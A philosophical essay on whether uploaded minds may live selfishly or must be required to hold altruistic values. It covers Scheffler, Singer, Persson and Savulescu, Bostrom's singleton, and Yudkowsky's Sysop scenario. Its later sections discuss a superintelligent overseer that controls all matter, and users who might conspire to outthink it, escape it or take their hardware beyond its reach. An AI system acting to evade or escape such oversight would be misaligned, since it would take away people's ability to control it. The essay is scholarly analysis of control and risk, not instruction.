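M is the extra weight the upload may give herself, and Scheffler did not fix a number for it. If M is 10 and giving away a resource would reduce her welfare by 5 units, she may keep it as long as the shortfall in net good is within the limit of 10 × 5 = 50. If others would gain 30 from the resource, the shortfall from keeping it is 30 − 5 = 25, so she may keep it. If they would gain 100, the shortfall is 95, so she must give it away. The dividing line is a gain of 55, or eleven times her loss.

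Under the formula, a full-altruism requirement is demanding because it sets M at zero. She must then give whenever others would gain more than she would lose, which means treating her own interests as equal to theirs. A requirement of near-equal weight allows M to be slightly above zero. A complete egoist would need an M with no upper limit.

Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that the formula permits harming people as well as failing to help them. Suppose the upload could gain 5 by seizing someone else's processor, and its owner would lose 30. Leaving it alone is the better act, but she would forgo the 5. The shortfall from seizing it is again 25, so with M = 10 she may take it. With larger numbers, the formula implies that anyone who may keep a sum of money instead of saving a stranger's life may also kill a stranger to get the same sum.

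The obvious fix is to add a separate rule against harming people, but Scheffler doubted that anyone had found a good rationale for such rules. A defender of selfish lives therefore needs two principles, although Scheffler wanted only one. The prerogative explains why the upload may keep what is hers, but another principle, perhaps self-ownership, has to explain why she may not take what belongs to other people. Defining a selfish life to exclude theft doesn't show that theft is wrong.

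### Wealth, cheap help and copies

Scheffler's prerogative protects the rich less, since they lose less welfare by giving. Suppose that each doubling of a person's computing power adds the same amount to her welfare. A unit of power is then worth a tenth as much to someone who has ten times as many units. With M = 10, the upload must keep giving until she is only eleven times as rich as the poorest person she could help. This rule would be severe even for most people living in rich countries today. An upload with a million times the resources of the poorest would have to give away almost everything, if there were enough poor people to receive it.

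Her defenders could raise M, though any particular number seems hard to justify. They could also cap the total a person is morally required to give over her lifetime, but a very long-lived upload might then reach her cap early and owe nothing for the next ten thousand years. Otherwise they have to follow Waldron and say that she ought to give but nobody may force her to.

Copying also lets uploads provide some kinds of help with little sacrifice by the original. An uploaded surgeon could send a copy to every hospital that needs one and stay at home herself. But the copies would still have to make the sacrifice, and if she is too selfish to spend her life in a hospital, they probably are too.

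It also matters whether the upload counts as the same agent as her copies. Suppose she gives a spare processor to a copy who would gain 5 from it, when a stranger would have gained 30, a shortfall of 25. If the copy is a different person, the upload herself would lose nothing by helping the stranger, so the prerogative does not cover her, even with her own losses weighted tenfold. If the copy counts as herself, she would lose 5, and ten times that exceeds the shortfall, so the prerogative covers her. A middle view would count the copy's loss only to the extent that she cares about the copy, as a parent might care about a child. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that closely related copies may share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property, but that does not settle whose interests count as hers.

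The harder problem is that copies reduce everyone else's share of common resources. If a thousand people live on a fund that pays everyone equally, and one of them, an upload, makes a thousand copies of herself, each person's share halves. She and her copies now collect slightly more than half the fund. She hasn't stolen anything, and each copy is a person with as good a claim to a share as anyone else.

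Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively and don't officially endorse them. They suggest that once minds can copy themselves quickly, a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run. They also suggest that a society that can mass-produce minds which reliably support a cause must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would also consider restricting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though these copies have the same moral status as anybody else.

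These limits don't depend on selfishness being wrong. An altruist who made a thousand copies to work for charity would drain the fund just as fast, and would have to obey the same rule. Nor do the limits forbid anyone to want more copies. They do show that "violating no one's rights" is a less stable standard for uploads than it is for us, because a right to an equal share means little until somebody decides how many people there may be. (Selection among copying lineages is a further reason for limits, and has more to do with safety.)

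The most extreme version of Singer's argument involves what Bostrom and Shulman call super-beneficiaries, digital minds with much stronger interests than ours. If such a mind gets far more good out of each unit of computing power than anyone else can, an impartial altruist should give it nearly everything. Bostrom and Shulman propose a compromise in which humans get 0.01 per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Because there would be so much wealth, it may also be at least 90 per cent as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as giving humans everything.

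This is encouraging for anyone who wants to live selfishly, since a tiny share of a very large total could support a magnificent selfish life. But the split doesn't follow from Scheffler's formula. If the super-beneficiaries would gain more than eleven times what the humans would lose by giving up the last 0.01 per cent, then with M = 10 the humans must give that up too. Bostrom and Shulman base their case for the split on compromise between moral views and between parties who might otherwise fight. They also say that two beings with equal moral status need not get equal treatment in every respect, and that many moral theories give people stronger reasons to help family and friends than strangers. So even if every digital person matters equally, that doesn't settle how much an upload must do for each of them.

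### Otter versus Yudkowsky

The transhumanists who argued about selfish uploads in 2000 mostly skipped these questions and asked what a selfish person should do. On 12 March, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) resumed an argument that he and den Otter had left unfinished some months earlier. The next day he listed what they agreed on, including that an AI's motives were a coin flip and that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. The first point in dispute was whether, "from a strictly selfish perspective", den Otter would do better to try to upload himself or to help build a Sysop, the rights-enforcing superintelligence Yudkowsky proposed.

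Yudkowsky put the chance that a Sysop would work at 30 per cent or more. He admitted that he had pulled this figure out of thin air, and later defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent. He put the chance that uploading without a Sysop would work for any given person at no more than 0.1 per cent, even if the technology existed, because he assumed a group of a thousand uploaders of whom only one could prevail. Den Otter thought the uploaders could deter each other from attacking, as nuclear powers do, so that most would survive.

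Yudkowsky told den Otter, "I am not attempting to persuade you to relinquish your selfishness," because he thought the right action was the same for egoists and altruists. His own numbers don't quite support this. He gave the Sysop route a 10 to 70 per cent chance of yielding 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, and the uploading route a 0.0000001 to 0.1 per cent chance of yielding 10⁵⁶. Even with the lowest odds for uploading and the highest for the Sysop, uploading yields more particles on average (10⁴⁷ against 7 × 10⁴⁶). An egoist should therefore prefer the Sysop only if the extra particles are worth very little to him. Den Otter more or less agreed that they were, since he said he cared about survival more than greed. But if extra resources are worth so little to a selfish upload, he loses little by giving them away, and Singer's argument is strongest in that case.

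Yudkowsky and Den Otter also disagreed about freedom. Yudkowsky said that people living inside a Sysop would feel no less free than if they were the only superintelligence, unless what they most wanted was to infringe other people's rights. Den Otter replied that he would be carrying a partial prison in his head, like the man in *A Clockwork Orange*. The comparison fits a Friendliness mandate better than a Sysop, because the man in that story is conditioned to feel sick at the thought of violence, while a Sysop would block an assault without changing his thoughts.

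Den Otter's defence of egoism does little to help someone who only wants to be left alone with her own resources. In the same message he praised the vampires in the television series *Angel* for their one sensible rule, that you can do what you want as long as you don't harm your own kind. That is close to the definition of a selfish life, but the rule protects only other vampires and allows them to eat people. He later wrote that altruism becomes redundant once a superintelligence can safely eliminate all competition. An upload who acted on that would be a predator, and neither Waldron's nor Scheffler's arguments would protect her.

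### Does it matter that selfishness evolved?

Both men thought it mattered where selfishness came from. Yudkowsky set out his view most fully the following year in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves. People have roughly the same goals, except that each person's goals refer to himself. An AI's goals would not centre on itself unless someone designed them that way, so it would have no selfish interests to renounce.

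Defenders of an upload's right to live selfishly can often draw on Yudkowsky. He wrote that suppressing the selfishness an evolved mind already has would be "untenable", especially if the mind could modify itself, and an upload is an evolved mind. But he meant that the suppression wouldn't last, not that it would violate a right. He also thought that our other instincts keep human selfishness in check, while a crude AI that valued only itself would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. An upload who deleted her sympathy and sense of fairness would have removed some of those checks, so his relatively relaxed view of ordinary human selfishness may not extend to hers.

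Den Otter had already replied in March 2000 that altruism evolved too. If an evolutionary origin makes selfishness arbitrary, it also makes Yudkowsky's wish to end human suffering arbitrary. This seems right as a response to the simple argument, because learning why we have a motive doesn't tell us whether it is a good one.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer made a more careful argument in 2012. They claimed that evolution easily explains why we would believe we have special reason to favour ourselves, whether or not we do, and that this undermines our confidence in the belief. Evolution explains kindness to relatives and allies in the same way. It does not so easily explain the belief that every stranger's welfare matters equally, so they thought that belief was not undermined. Den Otter's reply doesn't address this argument, because he was discussing altruism as a survival strategy and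 they were defending a kind of altruism that doesn't help us survive.

If they are right, the argument would count against an egoist who says that her interests really are more important than other people's. Scheffler's prerogative doesn't depend on that claim. Scheffler starts from the fact that people care about their own lives in a way that doesn't match an impartial ranking, and asks what morality can reasonably demand of them. Evolution may explain why they care, but sacrifices burden them just as much whatever the explanation. If an upload edited herself until she cared no more about her own life than about anyone else's, she would lose most of her reason for wanting the prerogative. The argument threatens Waldron's right to do wrong even less, because he is already prepared to grant that the selfish upload is acting wrongly.

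## The safety argument for requiring altruistic values

Defenders of a Friendliness mandate say they want to prevent harm to other people, which Waldron's and Scheffler's defences of a selfish life don't cover. They argue that a mind that might one day be able to kill everybody should not be free to stop caring whether it does. They can still allow an upload to be stingy, lonely or dull.

The best-developed version of this argument is about biological people. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made it in a 2008 paper on the dangers of making people cleverer, and have defended it in about a dozen papers since.

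### The argument from catastrophic harm

Persson and Savulescu begin by claiming that it is easier to harm than to help. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day, but hardly any will ever have the chance to save as many lives at once. Removing one of the many conditions a living body depends on can kill it, while keeping it alive requires nearly all of them. John Harris, their most persistent critic, called the claim "manifestly absurd" and cited permanent measures such as vaccines, which may save as many people as the disease ever killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took ten years and a programme in every country, whereas spreading a disease takes less time and less medical knowledge. They add that someone could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call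 Ultimate Harm, but no one could guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

Technology increases this power to harm and gives it to more people. In the mid-20th century only a few governments could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, using biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. With that many people able to do it, somebody will want to. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes Persson and Savulescu's term for such people, a "morally corrupt minority".

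Our motives, meanwhile, have hardly changed. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, note that for most of the past 150,000 years people lived in small groups and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Evolution gave us sympathy for relatives, friends and anyone suffering in front of us, but very little for distant strangers. We also feel about as sorry for one victim as for a hundred, and killing from a distance avoids the revulsion that the sight of blood would cause.

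Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can close the gap. People have had moral teachers since Confucius and Socrates, yet their morals have improved much less than their weapons. More teaching won't much help someone who already knows what is right but doesn't do it. So they want scientists to look for drugs, or neural or genetic treatments, that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and people to use them alongside education if the treatments prove safe.

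The argument for moral enhancement leads easily to compulsion. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, quotes the 2008 paper's claim that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who need it are "least likely to be inclined to use" it. According to Gibson, the pair later moved away from this position, and by 2017 they called their proposal cautious because the science was at an early stage and people might misuse the treatments. They still would not rule out imposing moral enhancement without consent, particularly on children, and they pointed out that even liberal states use coercion against killing and stealing. But those laws restrict conduct, so while they show that a state may sometimes coerce people, they don't show that it may coerce them into having better motives.

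### How the premises change for uploads

The premise about motives applies directly to uploads, since an upload starts with the same narrow sympathies as everyone else. If she acts only through a network, she may never see anyone she hurts.

The premise about harm is less straightforward, because an upload with backups on a dozen machines would be hard to kill and easy to rescue. But biological people have no backups, so they would have the most to fear from a hostile upload. Copying also multiplies some harms. In Hanson's example, pirates turn one stolen mind into millions of slaves.

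Self-modification adds a danger that Persson and Savulescu did not have to consider, because biological people can neglect their sympathy but can't quickly delete it. A modest mandate might therefore only stop uploads from removing the benevolence they already have. This would be easier to defend than requiring them to become more benevolent, but on Persson and Savulescu's view it would not be enough, because they think ordinary benevolence is already too weak for the powers we have.

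Engineers who can port a brain without understanding it don't know how to strengthen its altruism, so at first an authority could do little more than choose whom to upload. It might prefer to ban uploading until the right edits exist. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese make a similar argument against Persson and Savulescu, that delaying cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting such a delay, for much the same reason. A ban on uploading could be self-defeating in the same way, since researchers would probably need uploads to learn how to edit them.

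### A million minds

Suppose that there are N uploads, that each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that what one does is independent of what the others do. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is:

*yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

With a million uploads and a p of one in ten million, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent. Each upload would cause a catastrophe only once every ten million years on average, so none would seem dangerous to her friends. Yet their society has only about an even chance of getting through seven years without one. If an authority made 99 per cent of the uploads perfectly safe, ten thousand risky minds would remain and the yearly risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The society would then have about an even chance of going nearly seven centuries without a catastrophe.

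A defender of the mandate can point out that if the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion biological people, a chance of one in ten million per upload per year amounts to 800 expected deaths per upload per year. A driver that dangerous would lose his licence. If the harm principle covers risks as well as actual harms, it seems to allow interference on these figures, even though almost every upload the authority interfered with would have been harmless.

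The figures are invented, though, and they don't fit people today. At odds of one in ten million a year, eight billion people would cause about 800 catastrophes annually. Those odds are plausible only for uploads far more powerful than we are. An upload who runs at human speed on one rented machine is probably no more dangerous than her neighbours, and the argument is no reason to require better motives of her than of them. It supports a mandate only for very powerful minds, much like the exception Bostrom made for beings capable of taking over the planet.

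A real edit would probably not make anyone perfectly safe either. If it halved each upload's risk, the yearly risk would fall to 4.9 per cent, then return to 9.5 per cent once the population doubled. According to *The Future of Human Evolution*, an upload population could double in days or less, so the benefit might last less than a week. Even the 99 per cent reduction would disappear after a hundredfold increase in risky minds, which takes fewer than seven doublings. A mandate would therefore achieve very little without a limit on copying.

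### A million copies of one person

The formula assumes independence, but copies of one person are not independent. Suppose one person in ten thousand has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and everyone else is harmless. The average is still one in ten million. A million uploads of different people would include about a hundred dangerous ones, and the yearly risk would again be about 9.5 per cent.

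Now suppose that the million uploads are all copies of one person picked at random. There is a 0.01 per cent chance that she is dangerous, in which case a catastrophe in the first year is almost certain. Otherwise, she and her copies are harmless, at least until the copies diverge. The risk in the first year is therefore about 0.01 per cent, far lower than for a million different people.

The people who copy themselves most will be those who most want to, and such ambition may go with other dangerous traits, so they may pose more risk than people picked at random. Copies may also trust each other enough to carry out a plan that no discontented person could manage alone. Still, an authority could examine one person carefully before allowing her to make a million copies, which would be far less intrusive than editing a million people afterwards.

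A mandate could create the same kind of dependence. If every upload receives the same edit, they all receive any flaw in it. A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic flaw would be as bad as about ten years at the 0.1 per cent annual risk that remained after the successful mandate. Persson and Savulescu discuss a related "bootstrapping" problem, in which morally imperfect people would have to administer moral enhancement and might misuse it. The title of a blog post by Andersson (2014), *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, suggests the same worry. Persson and Savulescu reply that doing nothing is also very risky, and that enhancement should become safer as more people undergo it. The second point assumes a gradual process in which people can learn from mistakes, and an authority that edited every upload overnight would not have that chance.

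### Lineages that grow faster

Uploads could lose most of what they value without any of them meaning harm. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings who remain conscious and enjoy things like humour, love, art and sport for their own sake. In a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", uploads who do nothing but drab, repetitive work gradually replace eudaemonic agents, because they produce more and so can afford more copies. Humans have largely escaped this kind of competition because we reproduce slowly and few of us want as many descendants as possible. If we did, many more men would try to donate to sperm banks. Uploads can copy themselves quickly, and a few who want as many copies as possible are enough to start the competition.

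Suppose that a hard-working lineage makes up 1 per cent of the population and grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 5 per cent. The lineage catches up after t years, where:

*0.01 × 1.10^t = 0.99 × 1.05^t*

This gives a t of about 99. After another 99 years, the lineage is 99 per cent of the population.

But in the first 99 years the slower group has also grown about 125 times larger, so it has lost only its majority. Bostrom distinguishes this from being driven to extinction, though he thinks it would still be a disaster, because the hard workers would use up resources that others could have put to better use. He also doubts that the slower group could protect its property forever. Under Mill's harm principle, people who lose a fair competition have no right to protection from their loss unless the winners used force or fraud. So the slower group could demand protection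 against robbery, but its shrinking share alone would not justify coercing anyone.

A mandate that kept fast-growing lineages out would also have to be almost perfect. If an authority screened the first uploads so well that the hard-working lineage started at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the lineage would still overtake the rest, after about 297 years instead of 99. To prevent the takeover, the authority would have to exclude the lineage completely or change the growth rates.

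Bostrom likewise calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main remedy. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. Checking each copy against the original would stop random errors, but minds also change as they learn and acquire new abilities. He would rather tax the uploads that threaten to crowd out the others and subsidise eudaemonic ones. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom admits that creating one could increase the risk of permanent global tyranny.

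His scheme leaves room for some required values. He suggests that a singleton could give the colonists it sends into space a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and make them pass that desire on to their offspring. This is much closer to a minimum-values requirement than to full altruism, but whether a desire to obey protected anyone's rights would depend on what the laws were.

### Hagen gives up leisure

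Bostrom's paper prompted an exchange on SL4 in the autumn of 2004. Sebastian Hagen wrote that, once uploaded, he might well turn himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind almost immediately. He wanted to serve "whatever has objective moral relevance" and planned to apply more intelligence to finding out what that was. He thought leisure would only slow him down, and he didn't see why humour, friendship or art should matter to the value of human life.

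On 1 October, Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what else human life consists of. He said Hagen's plan could mean either that Hagen would edit himself to stop wanting leisure, which would change his goals, or that he would remove his subjective experience, which would change how he reasoned. Wilson thought nobody should consider self-modification before understanding such basic issues. He feared that people who shared Hagen's attitude would eventually fill the universe with selfish replicators. He concluded that Hagen must not be able to make the change unless everyone who might be affected understood and approved of the consequences. Wilson attached this condition to Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that works out what humanity would want if it were better informed. Without such an AI, he thought, the danger was a reason to want Bostrom's singleton.

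Wilson's condition is far stricter than the harm principle. It would let one worried stranger veto another person's decision to stop enjoying music. If Hagen changed only himself and made no copies, it is hard to see what the stranger could complain about. Wilson feared that minds without human interests would multiply and claim a fundamental share of everyone's resources. Limits on copying and on those claims would address most of this, while leaving Hagen free to spend his own time as he liked.

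Requiring full altruism might even encourage the change that alarmed Wilson. An upload who must give strangers' interests the same weight as her own will find it hard to justify an hour of cards while any stranger needs help, and deleting her taste for cards would make that duty easier to bear.

### Dangerous altruists

Hagen wanted to do the right thing, and he was ready to delete much of himself while still unsure what the right thing was. A powerful upload like him might be more dangerous than a selfish one.

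Harris made a related objection to Persson and Savulescu, that stupid or incompetent people with access to terrible weapons are a problem as well as wicked ones. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and said they had discussed negligence themselves. They claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not sufficient. If half of each upload's risk comes from honest mistakes, a mandate that removed every bad motive would still leave a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent.

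Requiring altruism might also create risks, because altruism can give people reasons to act dangerously. A selfish upload has little to gain from a catastrophe that would destroy the economy she lives on. An altruist who wrongly believed that the catastrophe would end all suffering might cause it even if it killed her.

Large numbers of well-meaning people make this worse. Suppose a thousand altruistic uploads could each release a self-spreading edit that is meant to cure depression but would do terrible damage. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is above 99.99 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. A thousand uploads who cared only about themselves would probably not bother to release the edit.

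Strengthening altruism may also lead people to favour their own group. Persson and Savulescu report that the hormone oxytocin increases trust and generosity, but that in experiments it made people more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a group. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that greater empathy could improve how people treat their own group but make them retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Persson and Savulescu answer that moral reasoning has to widen the scope of people's altruism. That seems right, but a mandate would then have to ensure good reasoning as well as good motives, and somebody would have to decide which conclusions count as good.

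Their own conclusions show how hard this would be. They think careful reasoning leads people to care about all sentient beings and to reject the act-omission doctrine, which holds that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help. They conclude from this that rich people should help the poor much more. But an upload who gave every being equal weight and rejected the doctrine could also conclude that humans should be replaced by minds that would get more happiness from the same resources. Whether or not the doctrine is right, most of us would want a very powerful upload to keep believing it.

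### How much altruism safety requires

An upload doesn't have to give anything away to avoid causing a catastrophe. One who spends all her computing power on pleasure and reliably leaves other people alone is as safe as one who spends it on famine relief, and safer than one who might kill for the greater good. Bostrom similarly says that many agents without eudaemonic interests are harmless or even useful, and that only those that threaten to crowd out agents with such interests are a hazard. So the safety argument mostly supports a minimum-values requirement.

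Defenders of the safety argument could ask for more than respect for rights, because some disasters have no individual wrongdoer. Persson and Savulescu estimate that humanity used about 1.4 times what the Earth could provide in 2015. They compare our weak sense of responsibility for climate change to that of people who ruin a lawn by each walking across it now and then. Uploads could exhaust a shared supply of energy in the same way, and a rule that each must respect the others' rights would not stop them until somebody had defined a fair share. But once somebody has, an upload only needs to accept the limit, which she can do without caring about others as much as herself.

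A better reason for asking more than the minimum is that a person's respect for rights might fail. A clever upload may persuade herself that she has found an exception to someone's rights, and sympathy for the victim would give her another reason to stop. This is a fair argument for keeping ordinary sympathy in very powerful minds. It doesn't show that they need equal concern for everybody, which might itself lead them to make such an exception.

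### Those who escape

A mandate also works only if enough people comply. Glannon (2018), in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, notes that a programme of moral enhancement would fail if enough people opted out, which is why Persson and Savulescu wanted to make it compulsory, even though this would restrict individual freedom. Compulsion would reduce the number who opt out, but some uploads would still escape it by running on computers whose owners don't check whether they comply.

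If the people who most need moral enhancement are the least willing to have it, which is the reason for making it compulsory, they are also the most likely to evade it. Suppose that 1 per cent of the population of a million, which includes a hundred dangerous uploads, escape the mandate. If those who escape are a random sample, they include about one dangerous upload, and the yearly risk falls to roughly 0.1 per cent. If they include all hundred, the risk stays at 9.5 per cent, and the authority has altered 990,000 harmless people without reducing it. The truth would presumably lie somewhere between, so we can't work out how much safer people are from the 99 per cent compliance rate alone.

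Requiring altruistic values might even leave the people who comply worse off. Persson and Savulescu explain our suspicion of strangers as a defence against free riders, who exploit indiscriminate generosity. An authority that made nearly everyone generous to strangers would weaken that defence while a few people willing to exploit them remained.

Gibson thinks a voluntary programme might work without reaching everyone. He compares immoral behaviour to an infection that spreads from person to person. If enough people took the enhancement, the behaviour would spread less even among those who had refused, as a disease does when enough people are vaccinated. In the simplest epidemic models, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. If each cruel person would corrupt three others, two-thirds of the population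 would need to be immune.

This may be true of gangs and terrorist movements, which need recruits. It helps less against a lone attacker, and least of all against an uploaded one, who can copy herself instead of recruiting. To be confident of stopping her, an authority would have to find almost every running mind and check its values. An authority with that much reach, such as a singleton that uses a superintelligence to police everyone, could probably also catch her preparing an attack. It would then have less need to change what she or anyone else wanted.

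## Restricting what uploads do instead of what they want

Defenders of restricting only what uploads do think this is enough for safety, because a desire harms nobody until somebody acts on it. If an authority could reliably block dangerous acts, an upload could delete her sympathy, despise her neighbours and spend everything on herself without putting them in any more danger.

A conduct rule also stops people who mean well. A rule against editing people without their consent would stop altruists from releasing a badly tested cure for depression, even though they might pass any test of benevolence. The authority can also correct its mistakes more easily when it restricts conduct. If it wrongly blocks an act, it can allow the act later, but if it wrongly rewrites a person's values, she may not want the old ones back.

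In principle the two approaches can be equally safe. Suppose that N uploads each have a probability p of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, and that the authority misses a fraction m of the attempts. For small risks:

*yearly risk ≈ N × p × m*

If there are a million uploads and p is one in ten million, as before, an authority that stops 99 per cent of attempts leaves a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent. This is the same risk as under a mandate that makes 99 per cent of the uploads perfectly safe, but the authority achieves it without altering any of them.

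Ordinary law works mostly by threatening to punish people afterwards. That threat is of little use against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to carry it out, so a conduct rule for very powerful uploads has to prevent catastrophic acts. Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario is the most extreme form of this idea.

### How the Sysop Scenario works

"Sysop" is short for "system operator". In *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom*, Zittrain (1997) used the word for the people who ran early online meeting places, and thought it was already a dusty anachronism. Someone who disliked one sysop could log off and find another. Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a superintelligent AI that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System.

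In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky starts with a Friendly AI that improves itself to superintelligence, develops nanotechnology, and then builds or becomes a Sysop. Everyone alive may upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System (there were about six billion people in 2001), or stay on Earth, perhaps only while they decide.

An upload owns her share of resources but does not control the hardware directly. She controls it through what Yudkowsky called the Sysop's API, the set of requests that the Sysop accepts from its users. To run a program, move some matter or edit her own memory, she sends the Sysop a request. The Sysop grants it unless doing so would kill, harm or alter anyone without that person's permission, or use more than her share. If it refuses, she gets an error message. The Sysop would also refuse to upload or upgrade someone against their will, which would block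 the mailing-list plan to upload the Amish by force.

Some people would hate feeling supervised. Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop could be invisible to such a person until he tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at someone else's house. Then he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds like a child's fantasy.

The Sysop permits selfishness because it considers only what a request would do to other people, not what the upload has done for them. It also permits self-modification, since the only person altered has agreed to it. An upload may ask to become a superintelligence, and she would probably be allowed to die if she chose to. In an August 2001 thread, a defender of the scenario stressed that no one would have to modify their mind.

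Copying needs a further rule. If the Sysop redivided the Solar System whenever somebody made a copy, humanity might clone itself into poverty within three subjective seconds. Yudkowsky proposed dividing it once and then requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen a minimum living space. This might be enough computing power to run at full speed and form new memories until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri. An upload whose share is worth a thousand minimums could make at most 999 copies, which would leave her with the same minimum as each of them. Because the copies use up only her own share, she can't drain a common fund by copying herself.

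### Why the Sysop cares about consent

Yudkowsky called the Sysop's own values "volition-based Friendliness". Under these values, the Sysop doesn't cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to do something about them where they occur, and tries to fulfil people's requests. Yudkowsky thought that letting each individual decide what is good made many moral problems much simpler. For instance, the Sysop need not decide whether life is better than death. On this view, killing someone is wrong because she doesn't want to die, and if she does want to, nobody should interfere.

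He held this view tentatively. He wrote that volition might be the only part of Friendliness that matters, but that a fully Friendly AI would have to understand everything else that goes into human ethics. (His later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, looks to what people would want if they knew more.)

The scenario therefore still requires benevolent values, but of one machine instead of a million people. The machine has no earlier wishes to override. But everyone's safety then depends on the builders getting that machine right.

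### "Sysop vs. Liberty"

Members of the transhumanist lists raised several objections to the scenario over about nine hours on 15 March 2001. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that his own nanobots would make his own computing hardware, yet the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with it. He blamed most of history's problems on people trying to control resources that weren't theirs. He saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely in a cage, and he chose freedom. He conceded that both were better than our present situation, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

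Yudkowsky answered such objections with a "Standing Challenge" to name one concrete thing that a person should be able to do but that a Sysop would prevent. Intangibles, such as having nanobots fully under one's control, didn't count. The challenge is a good test of whether a Sysop forbids too much, but it excludes Worley's complaint, which was about needing permission at all.

Jim Fehlinger pointed out that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients who conspired against it. As the clients grew, it would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever, and something could go wrong along the way. So he asked whether a client could take direct control of her own hardware and leave the Sysop irrevocably, whether two friends could leave together, and whether all the clients could unanimously decide to abandon it.

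Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided this role best served Friendliness, not an AI programmed to be a Sysop. He predicted this decision from his own understanding of the facts, but the scenario was not intrinsic to Friendliness, and he expected that a Friendly mind would never propose it if it turned out to be unnecessary. If some disaster broke the arrangement, the AI would give it up, and Fehlinger could leave in a lifeboat. Yudkowsky added that torture and child abuse might then return, but that the alternative was, by hypothesis, total extinction.

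This covers only emergencies, but Fehlinger also asked about people who want to leave when all is well. Yudkowsky's answer to another participant, Justin Corwin, implies that they mostly couldn't. When Corwin asked why he couldn't simply run, Yudkowsky said that any starship would be made of Solar System matter, all of which belonged to the Sysop's network, and that anything Corwin built on arrival would belong to it too. Only unmodified biological people could probably live safely without the network.

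The hardest of Fehlinger's cases to refuse is the one in which everybody wants to leave. No existing person needs protecting from the others, so the only reason to stop them is to protect minds they might later create and mistreat.

Someone called Emlyn complained that nobody, Yudkowsky included, knew what a Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky said that what mattered was how far people expected a Sysop to make such decisions correctly. In other words, he was asking them to trust its judgement, but Worley and Fehlinger wanted some protection in case it was bad.

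### Nozick's framework and the right to leave

Robert Nozick offered a different way to combine safety with freedom in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people start, join and leave communities as they like. A community may ban private property, impose a religion or regulate its members' diet, and a libertarian has no objection so long as the members joined voluntarily and can leave.

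This makes the full-altruism requirement legitimate within a voluntary community. A thousand uploads could found a community whose members must edit themselves to give strangers' interests equal weight, and could expel anyone who reverses the edit. An upload who would rather live selfishly can live somewhere else.

The right to leave is easy to undermine when minds can be edited. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the members of a strict community who most need to leave are often the least able to, because the community has raised them not to consider leaving. A community of uploads could quickly do the same by deleting its members' wish to leave. It could also release a copy of an unhappy member and keep the original, who would be no better off. So the framework would have to limit what communities may do to their members' desires, and guarantee that any member who asks to leave can do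 so, not just a copy.

Somebody must enforce these guarantees. Nozick assumed a central authority would, and a Sysop could fill that role. Yudkowsky allowed that communities might run their own virtual operating systems, or "Sysop skins", on top of the real one. But Fehlinger wanted to leave the framework itself, which Nozick's right to leave a community does not cover.

Nozick discussed people who reject the authority entirely, such as a man who insists on enforcing his own rights. He thought the dominant protection agency could forbid the man from using methods that put its clients at too much risk, provided it compensated him for the disadvantage. By that reasoning, the Sysop might be allowed to stop a would-be emigrant from taking her hardware beyond its reach, but it would owe her compensation, perhaps a larger share.

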